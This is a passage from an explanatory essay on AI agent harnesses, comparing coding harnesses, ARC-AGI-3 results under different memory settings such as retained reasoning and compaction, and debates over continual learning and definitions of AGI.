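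METR's comparison has limits too. Its agents worked without a user, while people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help, even though no user could respond. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex. But Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code barely changed when METR gave it four times as many tokens.

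A model's cost can vary far more between harnesses than its success rate. Vats and Golev found that Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, a factor of about 40, although the number of turns was similar. Some of this difference may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Liu and Han found that costs differed by anywhere from less than 10% to a factor of four, depending on the model. The more expensive harness didn't reliably solve more tasks.

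Every harness in these studies runs a loop and gives the model tools, so none of the comparisons measures what the loop contributes. They do suggest that the rest of the harness can be small. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code. Across four models and several hundred tasks, the average difference in success between the two was 0.2 points. This is good evidence that a capable model needs only a simple loop for coding. It may be weaker evidence for other kinds of work, because developers train their models heavily on coding in loops like these.

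### Can training absorb the loop?

In 2022, users got models to use chain of thought by putting worked examples in the prompt or telling the model to think step by step. *Agentic Software* (2026) credits such prompts with unlocking abilities that the models already had. Developers then trained models to reason this way without being told to, first by having them imitate written reasoning and later with reinforcement learning. A reasoning model now adjusts how long it reasons and often rechecks its work. So someone who tested a model in 2021 and concluded that it couldn't reason in steps would have been describing a temporary limit.

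Tool use has followed the same path. ReAct began as a way to prompt a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that models trained on whole sequences of tool calls can learn which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from errors. Chollet and colleagues expect commercial systems to incorporate general refinement loops as well.

Developers have a practical reason to move a harness's improvements into the model. As *Harness-Zero* (2026) points out, these improvements stay tied to that harness, and the best harness varies between tasks and models. *EvoIn* (2026) describes one way to move them. An agent develops a better procedure by revising its harness, then rewrites the records of its work so that the procedure reads as its own reasoning. Training on those records teaches the model to follow the procedure while using the original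 harness.

*Training with Harnesses* (2026) reports that models trained with the help of a harness did at least as well without it. On the legal cases, putting the harness back could make the model do worse. The trained model had learned to compare possible charges in both directions, and the harness interrupted this with similar past cases that often pointed to an obvious but wrong charge.

However, absorption doesn't always work. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) recorded a model working in a harness, then trained a model of the same size to write out the whole record in a single answer. For competition maths, the harness had Qwen3-1.7B write many attempts and combine them into new solutions. With 85 calls, it solved 43.6% of the problems. The trained model improved from about 31% before training to near 36%, where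 it levelled off. A trained 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap, though it may have been better at maths to begin with.

Part of the explanation is computational. Suppose the wires in the wiring problem carry current only one way. A harness can keep a list of the terminals it has reached and ask the model only whether a wire leads from one given terminal to another. For $N$ terminals, at most $N^2$ of these simple look-ups are needed to determine whether current can get from the fuse to the motor. Gai and colleagues prove that, if TC0 does not contain this problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes only about $\log n$ tokens cannot solve it alone for every input of length $n$.

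A model working alone can match one in a search harness if it is allowed to write more. On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a small model that had learned to write only part of the working did far worse alone than in a harness. Once it had learned to write at least 19 of the steps, it did equally well alone. So the fourth test is fair only if the model may write as much as the procedure requires, since otherwise it may fail just because its answer was too short.

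Models can also pass the fourth test by building the harness. *Meta-Harness* reports that Claude Code wrote harnesses for Opus 4.6 that beat a hand-built one on a benchmark of command-line tasks. This weakens the objection that the designer did the thinking, since the designer was a model. But the method tries many versions and compares their scores, and a plant with one broken machine can't provide hundreds of scored attempts.

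Training cannot absorb information that doesn't exist yet, such as the motor's temperature next Thursday.

### Does agency have to be inside the model?

Some researchers think a system doesn't count as a real agent while its harness does so much. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) distinguish "agentic" systems, whose competence comes from workflows that engineers designed, from "agentive" ones, whose abilities arise inside the system. They require goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning all to be internal. The learning requirement is especially strict. In a passage Downes (2026) quotes on his website, they describe an agent that updates its own parameters from experience during use and from situations it simulates with a world model.

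*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* analyses the same division but does not conclude that it is a mistake. "Cartesian" refers to Descartes' separation of mind and body. The cut separates a model that learned mostly by predicting text from its harness, and the two communicate only through text and structured commands. In a brain, however, prediction developed to help control the body, and the parts that predict are closely connected to those that act and remember.

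According to the paper, the division lets engineers add tools, record everything that crosses the boundary and block dangerous actions. But the model never receives anything the designers didn't think to put into text, and small changes to the format can change its behaviour. The paper predicts that these weaknesses will matter most in long tasks with constant feedback from the environment.

One reply is that people also rely on things outside their heads. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if the person depends on it as others depend on memory. A technician who keeps a repair log and uses a calculator is still just as much an agent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* answers that a harness can take over far more than a notebook does, including memory as a whole and the choice of actions. This difference is real when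 the harness decides what to record and what to do next, but it is much smaller in a simple loop, where the model decides what to write in its notes, when to read them and which tool to call.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues instead that the agent is the whole organised loop, not any one of its components. If so, it hardly matters which component performs a given function. Much of this dispute, like the one between the two engineers at the bottling plant, is about what to count as part of the agent.

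Part of this can be tested by changing the harness. If the harness made most of the important decisions, changing it should change which tasks the system solves. Liu and Han found that on their hardest coding tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. Switching models changed 26%. Agents with the same model also edited nearly the same files in different harnesses as in repeated runs. For this kind of work, most of the decisions that affect the result already seem to come from the model. These runs did not test the requirement for learning, because the models' weights stayed the same throughout.

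## What happened when the same models played ARC-AGI-3 in different harnesses?

In the studies of coding agents, switching harnesses usually changed a model's success rate by a few points. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in one harness and 98% in another at the same reasoning-effort setting. The harnesses differed mainly in how much the model could remember from one move to the next, and neither contained advice about the games.

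### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, made 135 games for the benchmark. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The screen shows no words or numbers, and nobody explains the controls or how to win.

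In the game CD82, for instance, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern in the top-left corner. This requires all four abilities the foundation wants the games to test. The player has to explore, by pressing keys until one turns the bucket, and build a model of how the bucket's position affects the result. They also have to set a goal, by guessing that the pattern is the target, and plan the turns and dips that produce it. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who forgets what a key does has to find out again.

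A single-step model could list moves after seeing the first screen, but it couldn't find out what the keys do. Guessing would help little, because the foundation checked that a million random moves would not complete any level after the first. Every score below therefore comes from a model run in a loop.

### How the scoring works

The score for a level compares the model's number of actions with people's. If people typically need $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the score is

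$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%, and zero if the model doesn't finish. A model that takes 100 actions where people need 10 scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%. In an official run it wouldn't even get the 1%, because the foundation stops a model that has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. The lowest possible score for a finished level is therefore about 4%.

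Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of one, level 2 a weight of two, and so on. Suppose that in a six-level game a model matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1+2+3+4\times 0.25}{1+2+3+4+5+6} = \frac{7}{21} \approx 33\%$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all games. Only actions that affect the game count. A model can write thousands of words before each move without losing points, so the score reflects how much experience it needs, and ignores how much computation it uses.

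ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation got its human figures by paying members of the public to play games they had never seen, in 90-minute sessions. At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's result. After the launch, the foundation switched to the median result among those who finished the level, because a single lucky run could set the earlier baseline. The new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point.

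The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. A typical player does much worse than that suggests. In the records for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) finished every level. OpenAI estimates from these records that the average tester would have scored 48%. The records don't support Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score more than 90%. To score 100%, a player has to finish essentially every level about as efficiently as the median person who finished it.

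### From under 1% to 81%

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the foundation uses to test companies' models, and 55 fully private games for its annual competition. Official scores come from the semi-private games because anyone can prepare for the public ones. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

The table shows official scores on the semi-private games in what the foundation now calls the standard harness, which gives every model the same short prompt and no tools.

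| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The last two scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released on December 4. In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Fable 5.2's score as 79%, so the exact figure is a little uncertain, but Fable 5.2 leads with either score.

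Scores on the public games can't substitute for these semi-private scores. The foundation's paper calls the public set easier than the semi-private set, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* calls it harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, did better on the public games, scoring 13.3% in the standard harness compared with 7.8% on the semi-private games.

### A harness that worked on one game

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run code to search the record of its earlier moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On the game BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

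The foundation concluded that the model's low scores didn't come from trouble reading the grid, because the model could play TR87 well through the same text interface. The gain didn't extend to BP35, so the foundation also decided that specially engineered harnesses are not a useful way to measure progress towards general intelligence. It left them off the official leaderboard and set up a separate one for them, whose scores it doesn't normally verify.

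The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. The harness builders worked from three games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, so TR87, the game with the high score, should have been as new to them as BP35, although The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes it as one they knew. The harness therefore carried over to at least one game its designers hadn't seen, which was the first of the four tests in the previous section. BP35 also seems to be much harder, since only 2 of the 14 people who tried it finished, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. Adding a good way to search memory might be enough for a player to succeed at TR87 but not nearly enough for BP35.

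The idea has also lasted. Alexis Fox, first author of the Duke harness paper, and colleagues won first place in the foundation's 2026 paper competition. Faisal describes their method as giving the model a complete history of what it saw and did, which it can search with code.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol could not remember

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled its developers because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what they found when they examined its attempts.

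After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them. In CD82, for example, it might have reasoned at length about how the bucket's angle affects the paint, then pressed a key. On the next turn it would see the key press, perhaps with a short comment, and would have to redo the reasoning about the angle.

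The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ cells, so at one character per cell, at most 42 screens fit. Even a person needs about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of the game VC33, so a model playing it would lose the start of the level before reaching the end. It would also have lost the lessons of the first five levels, unless it had kept repeating them in its notes.

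OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that Codex also uses: retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction, which condenses old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. With its earlier conclusions still available, it reasoned more briefly before each move, and its strategies became more coherent. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

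Both runs used the same weights and games, and neither harness explained the rules, so the experiment is good evidence that poor memory had been holding GPT-5.6 Sol back. It is weaker evidence about which kind of memory matters, because the 38.3% result came from both settings together. OpenAI had a stake in the outcome, but the games are public and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

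The finding casts some doubt on the diagnosis in ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reviewed 160 replays by two models that scored under 1%. It concluded that the models noticed what individual actions did but didn't turn this into a theory of the game, mistook new games for familiar ones, and could finish a level without understanding why. For example, Opus 4.7 completed the first level of KA59 in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did. The second level required the right idea, and the model never recovered.

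That looks like a failure of reasoning, but another of the foundation's examples could also be a failure of memory. In AR25, GPT-5.5 recognised that objects moved as mirror images of each other, then kept returning to other possibilities, including *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong*. A model that loses its earlier reasoning after each move might well keep reopening a question it has already answered.

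### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the second arrangement the Provider Adapter harness. It keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, using features that OpenAI built. The foundation ran six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much private reasoning the model does. These are the scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100:

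| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

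With the provider's memory features, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The scores were within about three points of each other, and their order may be due to chance, since the foundation runs each combination only once. The well-known 99.9% is the best of six attempts. In the standard harness, going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score. One explanation is that a model that forgets its conclusions has to reach them again on every turn, and is more likely to succeed if it reasons more.

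Better memory also saved tokens and time. Both harnesses finished the same game at the same effort in 167 of a possible 480 cases across the public and semi-private sets. In those cases, the runs with the provider's features used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

With these features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. On average it needed about half as many. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. It now says that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

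### The harness or the model?

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline is overstated. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's July experiment, and it scored 38.3%. That score is from the public games, so the gap to Astra's 99.9% is only approximate, but the difference between the game sets is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The memory features made a large difference with both models, as did switching to the newer model in both harnesses.

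Later models show the same pattern. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with its provider's features. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5%, so the effect is not limited to OpenAI's models. The harness can also change how models rank. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but it can at best tie GPT-6.2 Astra when both use their providers' features.

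### What "none" leaves switched on

With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the provider's features. This does not necessarily mean that a model with a good memory can master almost every game without thinking.

But the setting only turns off the private reasoning. The model still writes a reply on every turn, which can contain more than the name of a key. The prompt in the standard harness tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. Astra used this space for compact notes on the state of the game. One read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes listed several moves to make in order. If the model writes something like this before it names its action, it produces a short chain of thought, with a forward pass for every token.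 The runs with no reasoning effort therefore don't measure what the model can do in a single forward pass.

The strangest result in the table is that Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This might also be because the harness keeps the visible reply but discards private reasoning. At low effort, Astra may do its working in private, so the working is lost. With private reasoning off, any working has to go into the reply. Comparing the replies at the two settings would test this explanation.

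The provider's features helped a lot even though there was presumably little or no private reasoning to retain. The most likely explanation is that most of the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% came from compaction, which keeps a summary of the early game. If so, losing old moves may have done more harm than OpenAI suggests, at least in these runs. But the foundation switched both features together, and it describes the reasoning state passed between requests as opaque, so outsiders can't see what it contains.

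A cleaner experiment would turn on each feature separately and include runs in which the model may reply only with an action. Those runs would come close to testing a single decision without written reasoning, repeated many times with memory. They would still not test a single-step model, because the game would respond to every move. As with the coding harnesses, none of the existing results shows how much the loop itself contributes.

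### Which harness gives a fair test?

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded to the July experiment by ruling out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that tests are harder to compare when each company uses different settings, but thinks this is tolerable if the settings and costs are reported clearly. The Decoder interprets this as a concession that the original test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

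Part of the quarrel was about whether every company's models were tested on equal terms, even in the standard harness. The foundation may have tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. The Decoder's headline comparison is flawed for a different reason, because it uses scores from different sets of games, 38.3% for OpenAI on the public games and 30.2% for Opus 5 on the semi-private ones.

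OpenAI argues that a test should run a model the way people use it. It trains its models to think in private messages that stay in the conversation, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex. This training does little to encourage a model to copy its plans into its replies, so a harness that discards the private messages can repeatedly erase the model's record of its plans and earlier work.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it tests models from different companies under the same conditions and lets each model decide what to write down. All the information needed to solve a game is available, and the foundation thinks that should be enough for a future AGI. Fable 5.2's score suggests that this expectation is reasonable.

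The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position. The foundation's policy is to test people and machines the same way as far as possible, and no human tester had to forget their reasoning after each move. The testers had no notepad either, but they hardly needed one for a game that lasts a few minutes. The provider's features also contain nothing about the games, so the gain can't come from a designer who had already worked out the answers. The Provider Adapter harness therefore seems the better choice for measuring how well a system learns an unfamiliar game. The standard harness measures the narrower ability to choose what to remember and put it into words without help from other software. That is useful to know about a model that may be used in other people's software.

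Since September, the foundation has reported both results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference between them.

### Scores from companies with a harness to promote

Tools can raise scores further, but the most striking results come from companies that make harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own open-source harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. The harness writes the game's history to a file, and the model can search the file and run its own programs. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. Strands Agents also mentions a claim that Opus 5 scored 100% in an NVIDIA harness.

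These claims may well be accurate, and general tools like a command line contain no knowledge of the games. But 25 is the size of the public set, whose games anyone can study while designing a harness, and the official score comes from the semi-private set. So we can't tell from the difference between 99.95% and 30.16% how much the harness contributed.

ARC Prize also ran Astra with a code interpreter, in a research harness called PRO-LONG. In TU93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. It used a fourth program to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the result as the performance of the model and its tools together, because its human testers couldn't write programs.

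The foundation's competition shows what people can achieve when they build a system specifically for these games. The entries run offline, without the leading companies' models. The leading entry at the end of June was a small open language model from Tufa Labs that plays by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). By December, Tufa Labs had won the contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness, although the competition uses different games. It would be odd to conclude that the small system is more generally intelligent. The foundation's rule against purpose-built systems is meant to keep scores like this off the official leaderboard.

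### Why the foundation doesn't call it general intelligence

The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and TNW quotes its co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had already warned at the launch, before the high score, that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games test only a small part of that ability, because their rules are deterministic, each has a fixed goal, and all use the same grid and a handful of controls.

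Critics could object that the foundation replaces its test whenever models pass it. It is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027 and which Faisal says will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. The foundation openly describes the gap it measures as a moving target, so this isn't deceptive. But it has sometimes been less careful about what low scores show. On its page about human testing, it said that we do not yet have AGI and called the human data "the receipt". If low scores were evidence that models lacked general intelligence, scores near 100% must be some evidence that they are getting closer to it.

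How much evidence the scores provide depends partly on how unfamiliar the games still are to the models. The foundation suspects that models learned the format of its earlier puzzles in training. In one test, Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code although its prompt hadn't mentioned it. A developer could prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3 by training it on many similar games, and there is no reliable way to detect this on the official leaderboard.

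The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though it doesn't show what Anthropic did. The ARC Prize team credits Opus 5's score to better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and the same question applies to every later model in the table.

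Preparation of this kind can't explain the differences between harnesses, because each comparison uses the same trained model. But it affects what a score near 100% means under Chollet's definition, which considers how far a task differs from what the system has practised.

The games are also short. People who finished one took a median of about eight minutes, so in a typical game a model has to remember its discoveries for a few hundred moves at most. The scoring doesn't require a model to apply what it learned in one game to another, or to get better at learning games after playing fifty.

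## Can notes and long contexts replace learning?

A typical ARC-AGI-3 game lasts a few minutes, while a job lasts much longer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that employers often find new staff take six months to become worth more than they cost. An AI system in such a job would still need to know in June what it learned in January. It could keep a full record of its work in its context window, save notes and look them up, or change its weights.

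### Six months at the bottling plant

Suppose the plant hires a new technician. In her first week she learns that line 3 needs a rinse before it restarts. By the third month she knows which faults tend to follow a change of bottle size. By the sixth she can hear a worn bearing before any sensor detects it.

A model with a long enough context window could do the job with a prompt that contains everything since the first day. If the technician reads, hears and says 20,000 words a day, 125 working days come to 2.5 million words, or about 3.3 million tokens. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on an AI news site. A two-million-token window would last about 75 working days, into the fourth month. Recordings of bearings would fill it much sooner. While the record fits, the model can connect a remark from the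 second week with a breakdown in the fourteenth, even if nobody thought the remark mattered at the time. But it has to find that remark among more than a million words, and models tend to get worse at this as the context grows.

Notes take up much less space, and because only a few go into each prompt, the total can grow for years. The rule about rinsing line 3 is easy to write down and find. A fact that seems unimportant at the time is harder to keep. A search for notes on bearings may also miss one about taller bottles, even if the taller bottles wore the bearing out.

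Developers could change the weights by training the model on the repair records and on recordings of good and bad bearings. The model would then need neither in its prompt, and it might recognise a bad bearing that sounds slightly different from all the recordings. But nobody could read what the model had learned, correct a single mistake in it or easily delete it, and the training might damage the model's other abilities.

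### Why new learning can erase old

A neural network stores many abilities in the same weights, so a change that helps with one task can spoil another. A model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Suppose both weights are 1, which gives the correct answer of 2 for the inputs (1, 1). A new task requires an answer of 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the second input is 0, so only $w_1$ changes, from 1 to 3. The model now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one is 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answers to both tasks, but training on the new example leaves $w_2$ at 1.

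Researchers call a sudden and severe loss of this kind in large networks catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer mentions some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

If the old example stays in the training data, training finds the weights 3 and −1. Developers do the same when they mix old data with new, but the model then has to keep training on material it has already learned. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, called a LoRA adapter. This works well for small adjustments but less well for large new skills.

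Developers also have reasons besides forgetting to keep weights fixed during use. If every conversation changed a shared model, malicious users could teach it to misbehave. Even lessons taught in good faith might not apply elsewhere, since a rule about line 3 at one plant could be wrong for every other plant that uses the model.

### The case for lasting learning

In a June 2025 essay, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. No student will play well, however good the notes get. Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make many small improvements as they practise.

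This argument is convincing for skills that are hard to put into words, such as hearing a worn bearing, but less so for the rule about line 3. Language models also aren't beginners at most of the work people give them. A programming agent that reads notes about an unfamiliar codebase is more like an experienced saxophonist who reads a colleague's notes on a new piece.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue more broadly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is running out of useful human data in fields like mathematics and science. They think a system limited to such data can't go far beyond what people know. They want agents to learn mostly from a stream of their own experience that continues for months or years instead of restarting with each conversation. The rewards would come from measurable effects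 in the world, such as a lower heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. One of their examples is a health assistant that follows someone's sleep and activity for months and adapts its advice to the results.

They also cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This shows how valuable experience is in training, but a system can get that experience before anyone uses it, as AlphaGo Zero did. During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof also continued to train on variations of the problems it was trying to solve, which is a better example of learning on the job.

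In 2026 Patel considered fields where a system can't get its experience in advance. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and see which attempts work, but they can't rerun a court case or an election a thousand times, and the result of a business decision may take years to appear. Patel estimates that models need about a million times as much data in training as people do. He thinks that to become good at such work, a system has to learn from scarce and ambiguous events as they happen.

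*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 conditions for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that no single advance can satisfy them all. If so, even a perfect solution to continual learning would not be enough. Bakshi tries to separate what any general intelligence would need from what people happen to have, but acknowledges that this is difficult with humans as the only example. Any of the conditions could be a useful human trait that some other kind of intelligence can do without.

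### The case for longer contexts

Patel's 2026 essay also presents the opposing view fairly. Training may be inefficient, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how quickly the model learns within a session, and that keeps improving. If six months of experience fitted into the context window, the model could learn on the job without changing its weights.

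Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known supporter of this view. Transformer reports that in August 2025 he called continual learning "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". In a 2026 interview with Patel, he suggested that broad training and learning within the context might together be enough for extremely capable systems, even if models never learn on the job as people do. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models would transform the world even without learning as people do.

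Models with fixed weights worked out unfamiliar rules in both ARC-AGI-3 and AlienCode, which supports part of this claim. Whether or not this counts as learning, it can do much of what people want from learning, at least for a few hours.

Patel doubts that it will extend to months. He cites a remark by Amodei that performance may drop if a model trains on short contexts and then has to use long ones. Patel asks why training on office tasks should prepare a model to build a business if training on short tasks doesn't prepare it well for long contexts. He also thinks people compress their experience as they learn, which helps them generalise, whereas a context window stores everything word for word and keeps growing.

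His other main argument is that it is wasteful for models to learn nothing lasting from their work for users, which takes 30–50% of developers' computing power. That is a strong commercial reason to find a way to update the weights. But it doesn't show that a system without such updates lacks intelligence, just as a consultant can be intelligent even if colleagues never read their reports.

### A definition that scores memory at zero

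*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts lasting memory as part of general intelligence. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each is worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

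GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. In mathematics, GPT-4 scored 4% and GPT-5 scored the full 10%. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tests for this ability include asking a system to summarise the end of a novel draft it read the day before, or to format a balance sheet by a standard that a user explained earlier in the week.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by relying on models' other strengths, a practice they call "capability contortions". A large context window substitutes for lasting memory, but it takes a lot of computation and, in their view, fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Searching a database helps a model that can't reliably recall what it knows, but it hides the lack of a memory that grows with experience. They suggest a real long-term memory might be a LoRA adapter that keeps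 changing as the model works.

The total score also hides the problem, because a system with full marks for everything else would reach 90% without remembering anything from one day to the next. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether such a system could count as generally intelligent, and criticises the equal weights for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores.

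Their own test questions raise another problem. A file of notes would be enough to answer most of them, including the ones about the novel and the balance sheet. Very few seem to require a skill that improves with practice, like the technician's ear for bearings. So the zero depends heavily on the rule that notes don't count. That rule needs to be justified, ideally with evidence that systems with notes fail at work that people with ordinary memories can do.

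The 57% is out of date for other abilities. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to infer a hidden rule from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it would do well. Nobody seems to have published newer scores, though. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the two models, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original figures. When executives at NVIDIA and OpenAI suggested in September that AGI had arrived, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) checked GPT-6 Astra against many proposed tests and noted that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the proposed abilities.

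### Does experience help?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much systems improve over a series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and the agent isn't told this. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it doesn't use. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other series involve a codebase, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

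A strong model may do well without learning anything, so the researchers ran each system twice on the same tasks. In one run it kept its experience, and in the other it started every task afresh. The gain is the difference between the average rewards $\bar r$, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with experience}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

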